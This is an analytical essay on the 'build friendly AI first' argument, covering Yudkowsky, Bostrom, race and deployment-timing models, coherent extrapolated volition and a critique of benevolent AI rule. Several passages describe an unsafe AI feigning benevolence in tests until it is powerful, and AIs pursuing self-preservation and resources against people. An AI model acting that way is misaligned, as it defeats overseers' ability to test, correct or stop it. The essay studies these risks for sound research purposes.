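# Whether the promise of a friendly AI justifies building one before careless or malevolent developers build theirs

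## Friendly, careless and malevolent AI

Friendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence whose aims are reliably good for people and stay so as it improves itself. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit. Yudkowsky and his colleagues came to believe that machines much cleverer than people could wipe out the human race, and their main remedy was to promote building a friendly one. Developers with far more money have since argued along similar lines that, because someone will build advanced AI in any case, a project that puts safety first should get there before careless or malevolent developers do. This build-first argument compares a world in which careful people build advanced AI with one in which they leave it to others, so judging it requires knowing what friendly, careless and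 malevolent AI would each be like.

### What the terms mean

The meaning of "friendly" shifted from conduct to motives in the Institute's first decade. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, whatever mechanism produces those actions. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) asked for benevolent motivations that stay stable while the AI rewrites itself. The later definition is stricter, since an AI can act well for a time for the wrong reasons.

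The 2001 treatise uses the example of an imaginary planet where two parties fight in the legislature over whether cars should drive on the left or the right. Both want fewer traffic deaths and disagree only about which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly AI in charge of traffic would send cars to whichever side is in fact safer, even if its programmers had backed the other one. It would not need a rule for every situation, because it would have the aim that the rules were meant to serve.

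Whether a friendly AI would stay friendly is a separate question, which Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate with Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people now. Similarly, an AI that cares about people, and can foresee what a change to its own code would do, has a reason to reject any change that would end its caring. A self-improving AI may make a million changes in sequence, and it must avoid catastrophe every time. But an AI with a bad aim would have the same reason to preserve it. The hard part is therefore choosing, from an enormous range of possible designs, one that prefers to be friendly from the start.

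A careless AI is a highly capable AI whose developers did too little work on its aims, and which harms people through indifference. The usual example is a machine assigned to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The machine turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem, killing humanity in the process. Yudkowsky raised this case in 2001 as an objection a sceptic might make to any short definition of friendliness. He answered that the story shocks people only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can tell that the machine has behaved badly. If developers could build an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement, they might not need to compromise on its design, but it is very uncertain that they could.

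A malevolent AI serves cruel, destructive or tyrannical aims, either because its makers designed it to or because the people who control it direct it to. The popular example is Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes a more sober example from 1966 by an author named Cade, who expected that any state able to build a superhuman machine would use it for major decisions of national policy and then rise to world domination. Cade thought this prospect alone guaranteed that someone would try, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship, and that the process would end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth. The machine would not need to hate anyone for this to happen, because the tyranny would come from how the state used it or how much control the state gave it.

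### Indifference, not malice

The Singularity Institute worried much more about carelessness than about malice in the machine. Yudkowsky and colleagues reasoned that people need scarce resources to stay alive, and that an AI may have other uses for those resources. A superintelligent AI, one whose general abilities far exceed those of humans, could use data networks and robots to harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If using that energy advanced its goal more than keeping people alive did, people would probably not survive.

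Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, point out that self-preservation, more resources and greater intelligence are useful steps towards almost any final goal, so an advanced AI would tend to pursue them whatever it ultimately wanted. They add that such an AI would correctly see that people object to losing their resources, and so would treat people as a threat to deal with. An AI that was indifferent to people could therefore act much as if it were at war with them.

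Malice, by contrast, seemed to the Institute to be a human trait that people read into machines. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) recalled old pulp magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had presumably never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Yudkowsky argued that people who expect an AI to resent its low status make the same mistake, because that resentment evolved in primates and a machine has no primate ancestors. He wrote that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

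This is a strong reply to stories of spontaneous robot rebellion. It is much weaker against Cade's worry, since a dictator with an obedient AI has all the human motives that the machine lacks. The argument from resources also assumes an AI that pursues its goal without any natural stopping point, and the 2010 paper claims only that many AIs would tend to do this.

When an AI is indifferent, its makers have usually made a mistake. Yudkowsky observed that few people would press a button they knew would destroy the world, so the person to worry about is someone who feels sure that the button does something else. Developers can survive not knowing how to make an AI friendly if they are aware that they do not know. He feared developers who believed, on vague grounds, that their AI would be friendly.

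### The intelligence explosion

These risks would be less grave if developers could build a bad AI, notice the fault and try again. The main reason to doubt that they could is an idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

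Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he had already written that the explosion might bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Both the hope behind Friendly AI and the condition it depends on were thus in print some forty years before the Institute existed.

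Whether there would be an intelligence explosion depends on two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest ones go first and the rest get harder. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the crucial quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The exact figure matters because the process has a threshold. Suppose, as a simplification, that each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements. One initial improvement then yields a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + ... improvements. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and in both cases the process dies out. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Nuclear reactors have the same threshold. In 1942, physicists in Chicago built a pile of graphite and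 uranium layer by layer, and the reaction faded each time until the fifty-seventh layer let it sustain itself.

Past the threshold, the speed of growth also depends on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical, a possibility that earlier discussion had mostly neglected.

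Data on whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion has only recently become available, and it points in different directions. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam is unconvinced. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the present feedback loop, in which AI helps improve AI, would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he allows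 that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. The loop could get stronger, and Anthropic's figures suggest how quickly AI's share of the work can change.

In a sudden intelligence explosion, the aims of the first advanced AI would shape everything afterwards. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give a further reason to expect suddenness, which they call computing overhang. If the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write, cheap computers will be plentiful by the time someone writes it, and the first human-level AI could soon run in a vast number of copies, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. People could then negotiate with it no better than chimpanzees can negotiate with people, and rival developers, with weaker machines, could not catch up. A careful developer would therefore have to succeed only once, but on the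 first attempt and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) took opposite sides on this point in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that a single project could suddenly pull far ahead of the others. If he is right, many AIs from many developers will coexist, and being first matters much less.

### Expected value

The build-first argument rests on comparing the expected values of these prospects, which are found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a patient choosing between two operations might measure value in years of life and count death during surgery as a loss of forty years.

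Bold operation: 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−40) = +5 years

Modest operation: 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × (−40) = +3.56 years

The bold operation has the higher expected value even though it kills one patient in ten. A big enough gain can outweigh a considerable chance of disaster, which some people consider a good reason to distrust the method. The possible gains and losses from AI are far larger. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that both success and failure could have consequences of any size, depending on how powerful the AI becomes. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to estimate the probabilities, whereas a surgeon has records of past operations.

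### Looking benevolent

People call AIs, futures and developers "benevolent", but a reason to trust one is often no reason to trust another.

An AI may behave well whenever people are watching. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because it couldn't achieve its goal if people destroyed it early. A friendly AI and an unfriendly one waiting to gain power could therefore give the same answers in tests.

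Describing a promised future is difficult because listeners fill in whatever the words leave out. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, machines follow a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Yudkowsky's short summary of what a Friendly AI would bring includes an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, and he noted that he wrote it to make sense to fellow humans, not to a young AI. Even a faithful description can go out of date. According to the 2010 paper, an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

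Developers may mean well and still be wrong about what their machine will do. For example, the founders of the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes the moment in late 2002 when he saw what his 1997 proposals would really have done.

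### From 2000 to 2025

Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in 2000. Its first long treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, came out in June 2001 and closed with a chapter on policy. Around 2003 the Institute turned from speeding AI up to making it friendly, a problem researchers now call alignment. Three companies later set out to build the general AI that the Institute had written about: DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021. In 2023, having lost most of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, MIRI began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named policy change and public communication as its new top priority. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed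 to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI has not given up its original hope, though. In a footnote to the strategy, it says it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human machines, and asks only that people first learn how to do so safely.

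## The argument as a comparison of expected values

The policy chapter near the end of *Creating Friendly AI* gives the first full statement of the build-first argument. Yudkowsky began the chapter by criticising people who respond to a dangerous technology by trying to stop all change. He wrote that society never stands still or goes back twenty years, so any workable proposal has to choose between possible changes. He quoted Machiavelli's warning that a state which avoids one inconvenience runs into another, and that prudence means recognising the less bad course and taking it as good.

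### Comparing risks

Yudkowsky worried about people to whom every risk of extinction looks equally unacceptable. Such a person may prefer a plan with a slim hope of avoiding all danger to a plan that accepts a moderate danger, even when the slim hope is far more likely to end in disaster. His example concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One course of action means facing a 20% risk of it. The other offers an "alleged" 5% chance of escaping the danger entirely and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. Yudkowsky left the multiplication to the reader:

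Trying to escape all risk: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855

Accepting the smaller risk: 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20

The attempt to escape therefore ends in catastrophe 85.5% of the time, more than four times as often as the plan with a 20% risk, even though it sounds safest and the other plan sounds reckless. For the two to be equally safe, the attempt would have to succeed about 78% of the time instead of 5%.

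The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on figures that Yudkowsky made up to illustrate a mistake in reasoning. If the supposedly moderate course carried an 80% risk, an attempt to escape would need to succeed only about 11% of the time to match it. If that risk were above 90%, any chance of escape would be better. MIRI's later turn towards halting AI development is consistent with the same method, given a much more pessimistic estimate of how a careful attempt would go.

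Yudkowsky argued that people must choose among risks and should take the risk of friendly AI first. Nanotechnology, biotechnology and nuclear technology were advancing too, but developers could give a conscience only to AI. A friendly AI employed in nanotechnology could work eagerly on defences and refuse to design weapons. Friendly AIs no cleverer than people could still push politics and research in a kinder direction, and a superintelligent one might deal with the remaining dangers outright. Success with nanotechnology would help much less with AI. Yudkowsky also believed that AI was the safer of the two technologies, but he called that logically irrelevant, because the choice depended on which success would do more to reduce the other danger.

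Yudkowsky also expected delay to make matters worse. As computers get faster, building an AI takes less insight, until perhaps any good hacker could do it, but making the AI friendly takes as much understanding as before. He concluded that a friendly AI should arrive soon after computers became powerful enough for any AI. This is a good reason for safety researchers to start early, but it is a reason against delaying AI itself only if, as he believed, nobody can do much to slow the growth of computing power. If people could slow it, a delay would give the researchers more time.

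### One gamble or two

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case for getting superintelligence early. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

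Bostrom counted superintelligence as protective because it could advise on policy and help with many other threats. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, through bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves and eat up the living world. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth on his list of eleven, which he offered as a basis for discussion. He expected these machines to be much easier to build than defences against them, which would leave a dangerous interval that a superintelligence could shorten. He conceded that superintelligence had its own dangers, but called them "dangers that we will have to face at some point no matter what". The main exception he allowed was if the best route to superintelligence is to scan human brains and run them as software, because nanotechnology would help a great deal with that and might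 need to come first.

A year later, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) presented the choice as one between facing one risk and facing two. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive it and then survive superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it may remove the danger from nanotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 30% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 40% chance.

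Nanotechnology first: 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 chance of survival

Superintelligence first: 0.60 chance of survival

Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". But care and speed can conflict, because developers who hurry have less time to make superintelligence safe. The calculation leaves this out, using the same 40% risk for superintelligence in either order. If hurrying raised that risk to 60%, the chance of survival with superintelligence first would be 0.40, slightly lower than the chance of surviving both risks in turn.

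The case for haste also weakens if the other danger is distant. Nobody has built the replicators that Bostrom feared, and AI has advanced much faster than molecular nanotechnology. Engineered viruses and nuclear war, which he also listed, are now better reasons to want a superintelligent protector soon.

### Careless rivals

Bostrom's two papers compare AI with other technologies and discuss competition between AI projects only briefly. *Why We Need Friendly AI* gives it much more weight. Muehlhauser and Bostrom replied to the proposal to keep a dangerous AI confined without internet access by arguing that if one team has built such an AI and confined it successfully, other teams are probably close behind and may be less cautious. Governments would see the advantage of building one first, and economic incentives already favour speed over safety. They added Oppenheimer's remark that when scientists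 see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

On this view, one careful team cannot make the world safe just by being careful with its own machine. It needs an AI that is safe to use, and with one it may both avert catastrophe and do "enormous good". Muehlhauser and Bostrom asked for research on strategy, technical research on safety, and efforts to make other people aware of the problem, but they did not say that a careful team should therefore race.

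Yudkowsky did take the further step in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a discussion with the grant-making organisation's Holden Karnofsky. He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". But MIRI's bylaws of the same year committed it to research, advice and raising awareness, and to building a smarter-than-human AI itself only "as necessary". A commenter quotes the bylaws under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) by Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the plan.

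### The premises

Fully stated, the build-first argument has six premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not the careful project does. (This is the inevitability premise.)
2. A careless or malevolent AI would be catastrophic.
3. Care raises the chance of a good outcome.
4. The careful project can win, meaning that it has a real chance of reaching advanced AI before its rivals.
5. Its joining the race does little harm.
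6. A friendly outcome would be very good.

The conclusion is that the careful project should build advanced AI. Early advocates defended some of the argument's premises at length but said little about others.

Proponents of the argument gave several reasons for thinking that AI is coming regardless. One is that people will want what it offers. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI promises both great benefits, such as an end to disease, and an advantage over competitors. The attraction of a friendly outcome is therefore both a reason for the careful project to build AI and a reason to expect that everyone else will try.

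In 2001, Yudkowsky was optimistic that a careful project could win. He expected that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the job. A project that skipped this work would therefore gain little time, and differences in funding or talent would probably matter more. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that developers could breed AIs by a kind of artificial evolution instead of designing them. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive that situation with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

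By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were warning of an arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. In such a race, a project that is careful enough to be worth supporting is also likely to lose. The argument for building a friendly AI first needs premises about both the project's care and its chance of winning, and evidence for one premise can be evidence against the other.

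Yudkowsky's reason for opposing regulation in 2001 raises a similar difficulty. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem of friendliness. If so, the leading projects would already be fairly safe, and one more careful project would add less safety than its founders hoped.

The claim that joining does little harm got the least attention. Yudkowsky discussed how rivals would pressure a Friendly AI project. For example, if the project increased its AI's intelligence in controlled steps, it would have to take those steps quickly enough to keep its lead. He hoped to persuade other projects to adopt his approach, but did not work out whether his own entry might make them hurry too.

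### A formula

Let a good outcome be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Let *w* be the chance that the careful project wins the race if it joins, and *s* the chance that its AI turns out well if it wins. Let *r* be the chance that a rival's AI turns out well if the careful project stays out, and *r′* the same chance if it joins. The last two may differ because of a race effect, in which one more competitor makes the others less safe.

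Joining: *ws* + (1 − *w*)*r′*

Staying out: *r*

The first term for joining covers the cases in which the careful project wins, and the second covers the cases in which it loses. Suppose, for illustration, that the careful project has a 20% chance of winning and a 50% chance of success if it wins. Suppose also that a rival's chance of success is 20% if the careful project stays out and 15% if it joins.

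Joining: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22

Staying out: 0.20

Joining is better by two percentage points. If the rivals' chance were 12.5% instead of 15%, the two options would be equal, and below that joining would be worse.

A rearrangement shows where the two points come from. The advantage of joining is equal to

*w*(*s* − *r*) − (1 − *w*)(*r* − *r′*)

The first part is the gain from sometimes replacing a less safe developer with a safer one, here 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The second part is the harm from making the rivals less safe in the cases where one of them still wins, here 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A project that will probably lose therefore has to be especially careful about its effect on others. At a 20% chance of winning, each point by which it lowers its rivals' safety cancels four points of its own safety advantage over them.

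The table shows how the result changes with other illustrative numbers. Staying out is worth 0.20 in every case.

| Case | *w* | *s* | *r′* | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Stronger race effect | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Careful project less likely to win | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.185 |
| Careful project only slightly safer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
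| Careful project much safer but slower | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.215 |
| Careful project an even bet to win | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.325 |

Small changes in the numbers reverse the verdict when the careful project is an outsider. When it has an even chance of winning, joining is better even if the rivals' chance of success drops to zero, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, which is more than 0.20. The argument is thus much stronger for a well-funded front-runner than for a small nonprofit. The formula can also favor slightly less care, even for a sincere project. If the project raised its chance of success from 50% to 80% but became half as likely to win, the total would fall slightly, from 0.22 to 0.215.

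Scoring every outcome as 1 or 0 is a simplification, but it has a precedent in Maxipok, a rule of thumb that Bostrom proposed in 2002. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom did not regard it as absolute, since there are other moral aims. When outcomes are scored only 1 or 0, an option's expected value equals its probability of a good outcome, so choosing the option with the highest expected value amounts to following Maxipok.

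The value of the promised future therefore doesn't affect which option is better. If a good outcome were worth a million instead of 1, joining would be worth 220,000 and staying out 200,000. The gap would be bigger, which matters for how much money and effort the project deserves, but joining would still be better. Likewise, if joining made things worse, raising the value of a good outcome would not change that. An advocate who only describes how wonderful a friendly AI would be has not yet given a reason to join the race. The size of the promise can affect the choice only if there are more than two possible values, for instance because a careful project's good future would be better than a rival's, or because some failures are worse than extinction.

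The formula also assumes that one developer wins and that its AI determines what happens afterwards. If Hanson is right that many AIs will develop side by side, *w* has no clear meaning, and a careful project might do some good with a share of the market even if it is never first.

Finally, a careful group has a third option, which is to stay out of the race and give its safety work to the developers who are in it. In the base example, this would be better than joining if it raised the rivals' chance of success from 20% to 23%. Muehlhauser and Bostrom mostly propose this kind of help. The Singularity Institute tried both approaches, starting its own project and urging others to adopt its ideas. Wei Dai suggested in 2004 that the Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and preparing for ways to increase human intelligence.

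### Beating a careless AI and beating no AI

In the base example, the careful project is right to join even though the result is still a catastrophe 78% of the time. The argument shows only that joining is better than leaving AI to careless developers, not that the world is better off than it would have been without advanced AI.

Suppose that humanity would have a 60% chance of a good future if nobody built advanced AI. Then joining (0.22) and staying out (0.20) are both far worse than that alternative. The careful project can ignore it only if nobody can bring it about, by a campaign to halt AI or by any other means, so the case for joining depends heavily on the inevitability premise. Yudkowsky's comparison of a 20% risk with an 85.5% risk depends on a similar judgement, since he gave the attempt to escape only a 5% chance of working.

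A person can consistently hold both that nobody should build advanced AI and that a careful project should build it if somebody else is going to. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay takes this position, provided the project really knows how to make its AI safe. Dai replied that MIRI would have deserved more sympathy if it had said, while pursuing its plan, that nobody should build advanced AI, but Dai did not recall MIRI ever saying so. Dai still would not endorse the commenter's position, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless.

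Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that every option is risky, including doing without advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during a dangerous operation but will eventually die of the disease without it.

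His simplest model counts only people who are alive now and measures how long they can expect to live. Without superintelligence they have about 40 more years on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence at once has a probability *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when

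(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The figure owes a lot to the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Average life expectancy breaks even at a 97% risk, but the model leaves out much that people care about when they decide which risks to take. At that level of risk, each person would almost certainly die at once, and a 3% chance of an enormous lifespan makes up the average. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for safety improving over time and for people caring less about years in the distant future. Many of these favour some delay, though usually of less than ten years, and he often recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds this position abhorrent in present circumstances. At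 58, Häggström is one of the existing people whose interests the model counts, but worries about being killed by AI before 65.

These calculations count only existing people, so they leave out the loss of all future generations, which was central to Bostrom's case in 2002. In the 2026 paper, he notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk, but he leaves that analysis for later work.

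*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* puts the survival of humanity at the centre instead. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In this model, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, *b*, for as long as it goes without superintelligence. Deploying a superintelligence carries a single risk, *p*, and ends the yearly one. Safety research reduces *p* by a proportion *k* each year. Waiting another year exposes humanity to *b* once more but makes the eventual deployment safer, and the best moment to stop waiting is when these two effects balance:

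*p* = *b* / (*b* + *k*)

If the yearly risk is 0.1% and safety research reduces the deployment risk by 10% a year, humanity should deploy when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%. From the base example's 78% risk, this would take roughly 44 years. Humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving both the wait and the deployment, compared with 22% if it deployed immediately.

The same formula helps to explain why Bostrom's models give much shorter waits. Someone with 40 years left to live has a yearly risk of death of around 2.5%. Raising *b* from 0.1% to that level raises the acceptable deployment risk to 20% and shortens the wait to about 14 years. Governments may be impatient for the same reason. One that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would accept a deployment risk of about 9%, which is far too high for humanity as a whole. Sharing safety work with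 such a rival could therefore do harm. If a new technique reduced the deployment risk from 15% to 5%, that government would stop waiting and launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

Both models treat the decision as if one person were making it for everyone. If all developers could agree to wait 44 years while safety research continued, the difference between 22% and 95% would matter far more than the two points the careful project gains by joining. But a single project cannot make the others wait by stopping its own work. In the base example, its rivals would continue, with a 20% chance that things go well.

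## How good a future run by a benevolent AI would be

Scoring every friendly outcome as 1 and every catastrophe as 0 assumes that a friendly AI would give people a future worth having, and that one such future is about as good as another. Critics dispute both assumptions. Some think a future under a benevolent AI would be bad even if the AI's builders made no mistakes.

### The Sysop Scenario

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky hoped for what he called apotheosis, the best world that the laws of physics and individual rights allow. People there would keep growing in intelligence and strength of character, rather than living in endless pleasure. They would not die, and there would be no limit on what they could become.

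He thought that a friendly superintelligence would probably bring this about by becoming a "Sysop", an old term for someone who runs a computer system. One AI would underlie the whole solar system, much as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer, and it would stop people from coercing one another. Each of the six billion people then alive could take a six-billionth share of the solar system and live there as software, or stay on Earth in a human body. To stop people from making so many copies of themselves that the copies were poor, the Sysop might require a minimum amount of computing power for each new citizen. Someone who disliked supervision might hardly notice it, because they could do anything with their own matter until they tried something like turning it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. They would then get an "illegal operation" error.

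Yudkowsky reached this idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in many independent "polises". The polises are at peace, but Yudkowsky doubted that this would last. If attack is stronger than defence at the limits of technology, one aggressor could destroy everyone else. He compared the arrival of new superintelligences to turning over a deck of cards, which sooner or later produces the ace of spades. If each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that there are none among the first hundred is about 37%, and among the first five hundred it is below 1%.

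If defence is stronger than offence, the danger is a "hell polis", where a ruling class creates and tortures trillions of victims behind defences nobody can break. A Sysop would prevent anyone from starting such a polis or a war.

These are good arguments against letting anyone launch a superintelligence unchecked. But several AIs might jointly stop a dangerous newcomer while it was still weak, so the arguments don't show that there must be only one superintelligence. An alliance that strong would still be as hard for ordinary people to resist as a single Sysop.

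The obvious worry is that nobody should have so much power. Yudkowsky replied that the tendency to abuse power, like resentment of low status, evolved in humans and need not appear in an AI. He made this conditional on power corrupting only humans. He also left the AI to decide whether it could itself be trusted. If the facts showed that no single entity could be, he argued, a friendly AI would choose a world of many independent civilisations instead.

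### Whose wishes count

A Sysop's rules would bind everyone, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want, rather than leaving the choice to the programmers.

He explained the idea with a man called Fred, who is choosing between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but go against his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Fred's volition also depends on the kind of person he wants to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. If the AI can determine that Fred is acting from hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified, murdering Steve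 is not part of Fred's volition.

Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where these wishes agree and leave options open where they do not. In judging agreement, it might give more weight to a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity than to a weak and muddled preference of 60%.

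Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wiser future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but perhaps a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Two days later, he decided that these rules were only guesses about a pleasant place to live, and that the first AI's main job would be to find out what system humanity wanted to replace it with.

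He argued for counting everyone's wishes because the programmers are ordinary people with no special right to decide, and because a scheme that favoured some groups would give the others a motive to fight over it. He also imagined advising programmers from al-Qaeda who sincerely feared ruining the future. He would tell them to consult the whole of humanity rather than trust their present beliefs, and he concluded that he should follow the same advice.

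Yudkowsky admitted that consulting humanity does not guarantee a good result. Perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind when the AI extrapolated their wishes. The selfish 80% would not vote for their own torture, but they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture those. Humanity's own volition would then permit the hell polis that the Sysop was meant to prevent. Yudkowsky refused to write in a rule against it, because programmers who corrected the answer whenever they disliked it would be taking over the world.

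His safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and could approve or reject it but not change it.

### The kind master

Even if the AI understood everyone's wishes perfectly, it would still have power over everyone. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this power alone would make its arrival a disaster. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers had control, people would survive at their sufferance, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

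Sparrow's argument relies on the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, people are unfree if they live under domination. Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

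Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge them. A law that citizens control can therefore restrict them without dominating them. A kind master can dominate without ever giving an order, much as a pet may roam the house only for as long as its owner allows it.

An advocate of Friendly AI might answer that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can effectively challenge it, a condition Pettit calls contestability. In Sparrow's phrase, a government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that it must give citizens reasons they accept and lose power if it fails to convince them. The ultimate check is that citizens can overthrow it. But nobody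 could overthrow a superintelligence, which is why people worry about whether one would be friendly.

Coherent extrapolated volition seems intended to meet this demand. Yudkowsky thought its philosophical advantage was that humanity would never hand its destiny to an "external god", and he expected direct voting to take over as people became wiser. But it still fails Pettit's test. The votes would count only because the AI chose to count them, and the Last Judge's power would end at launch.

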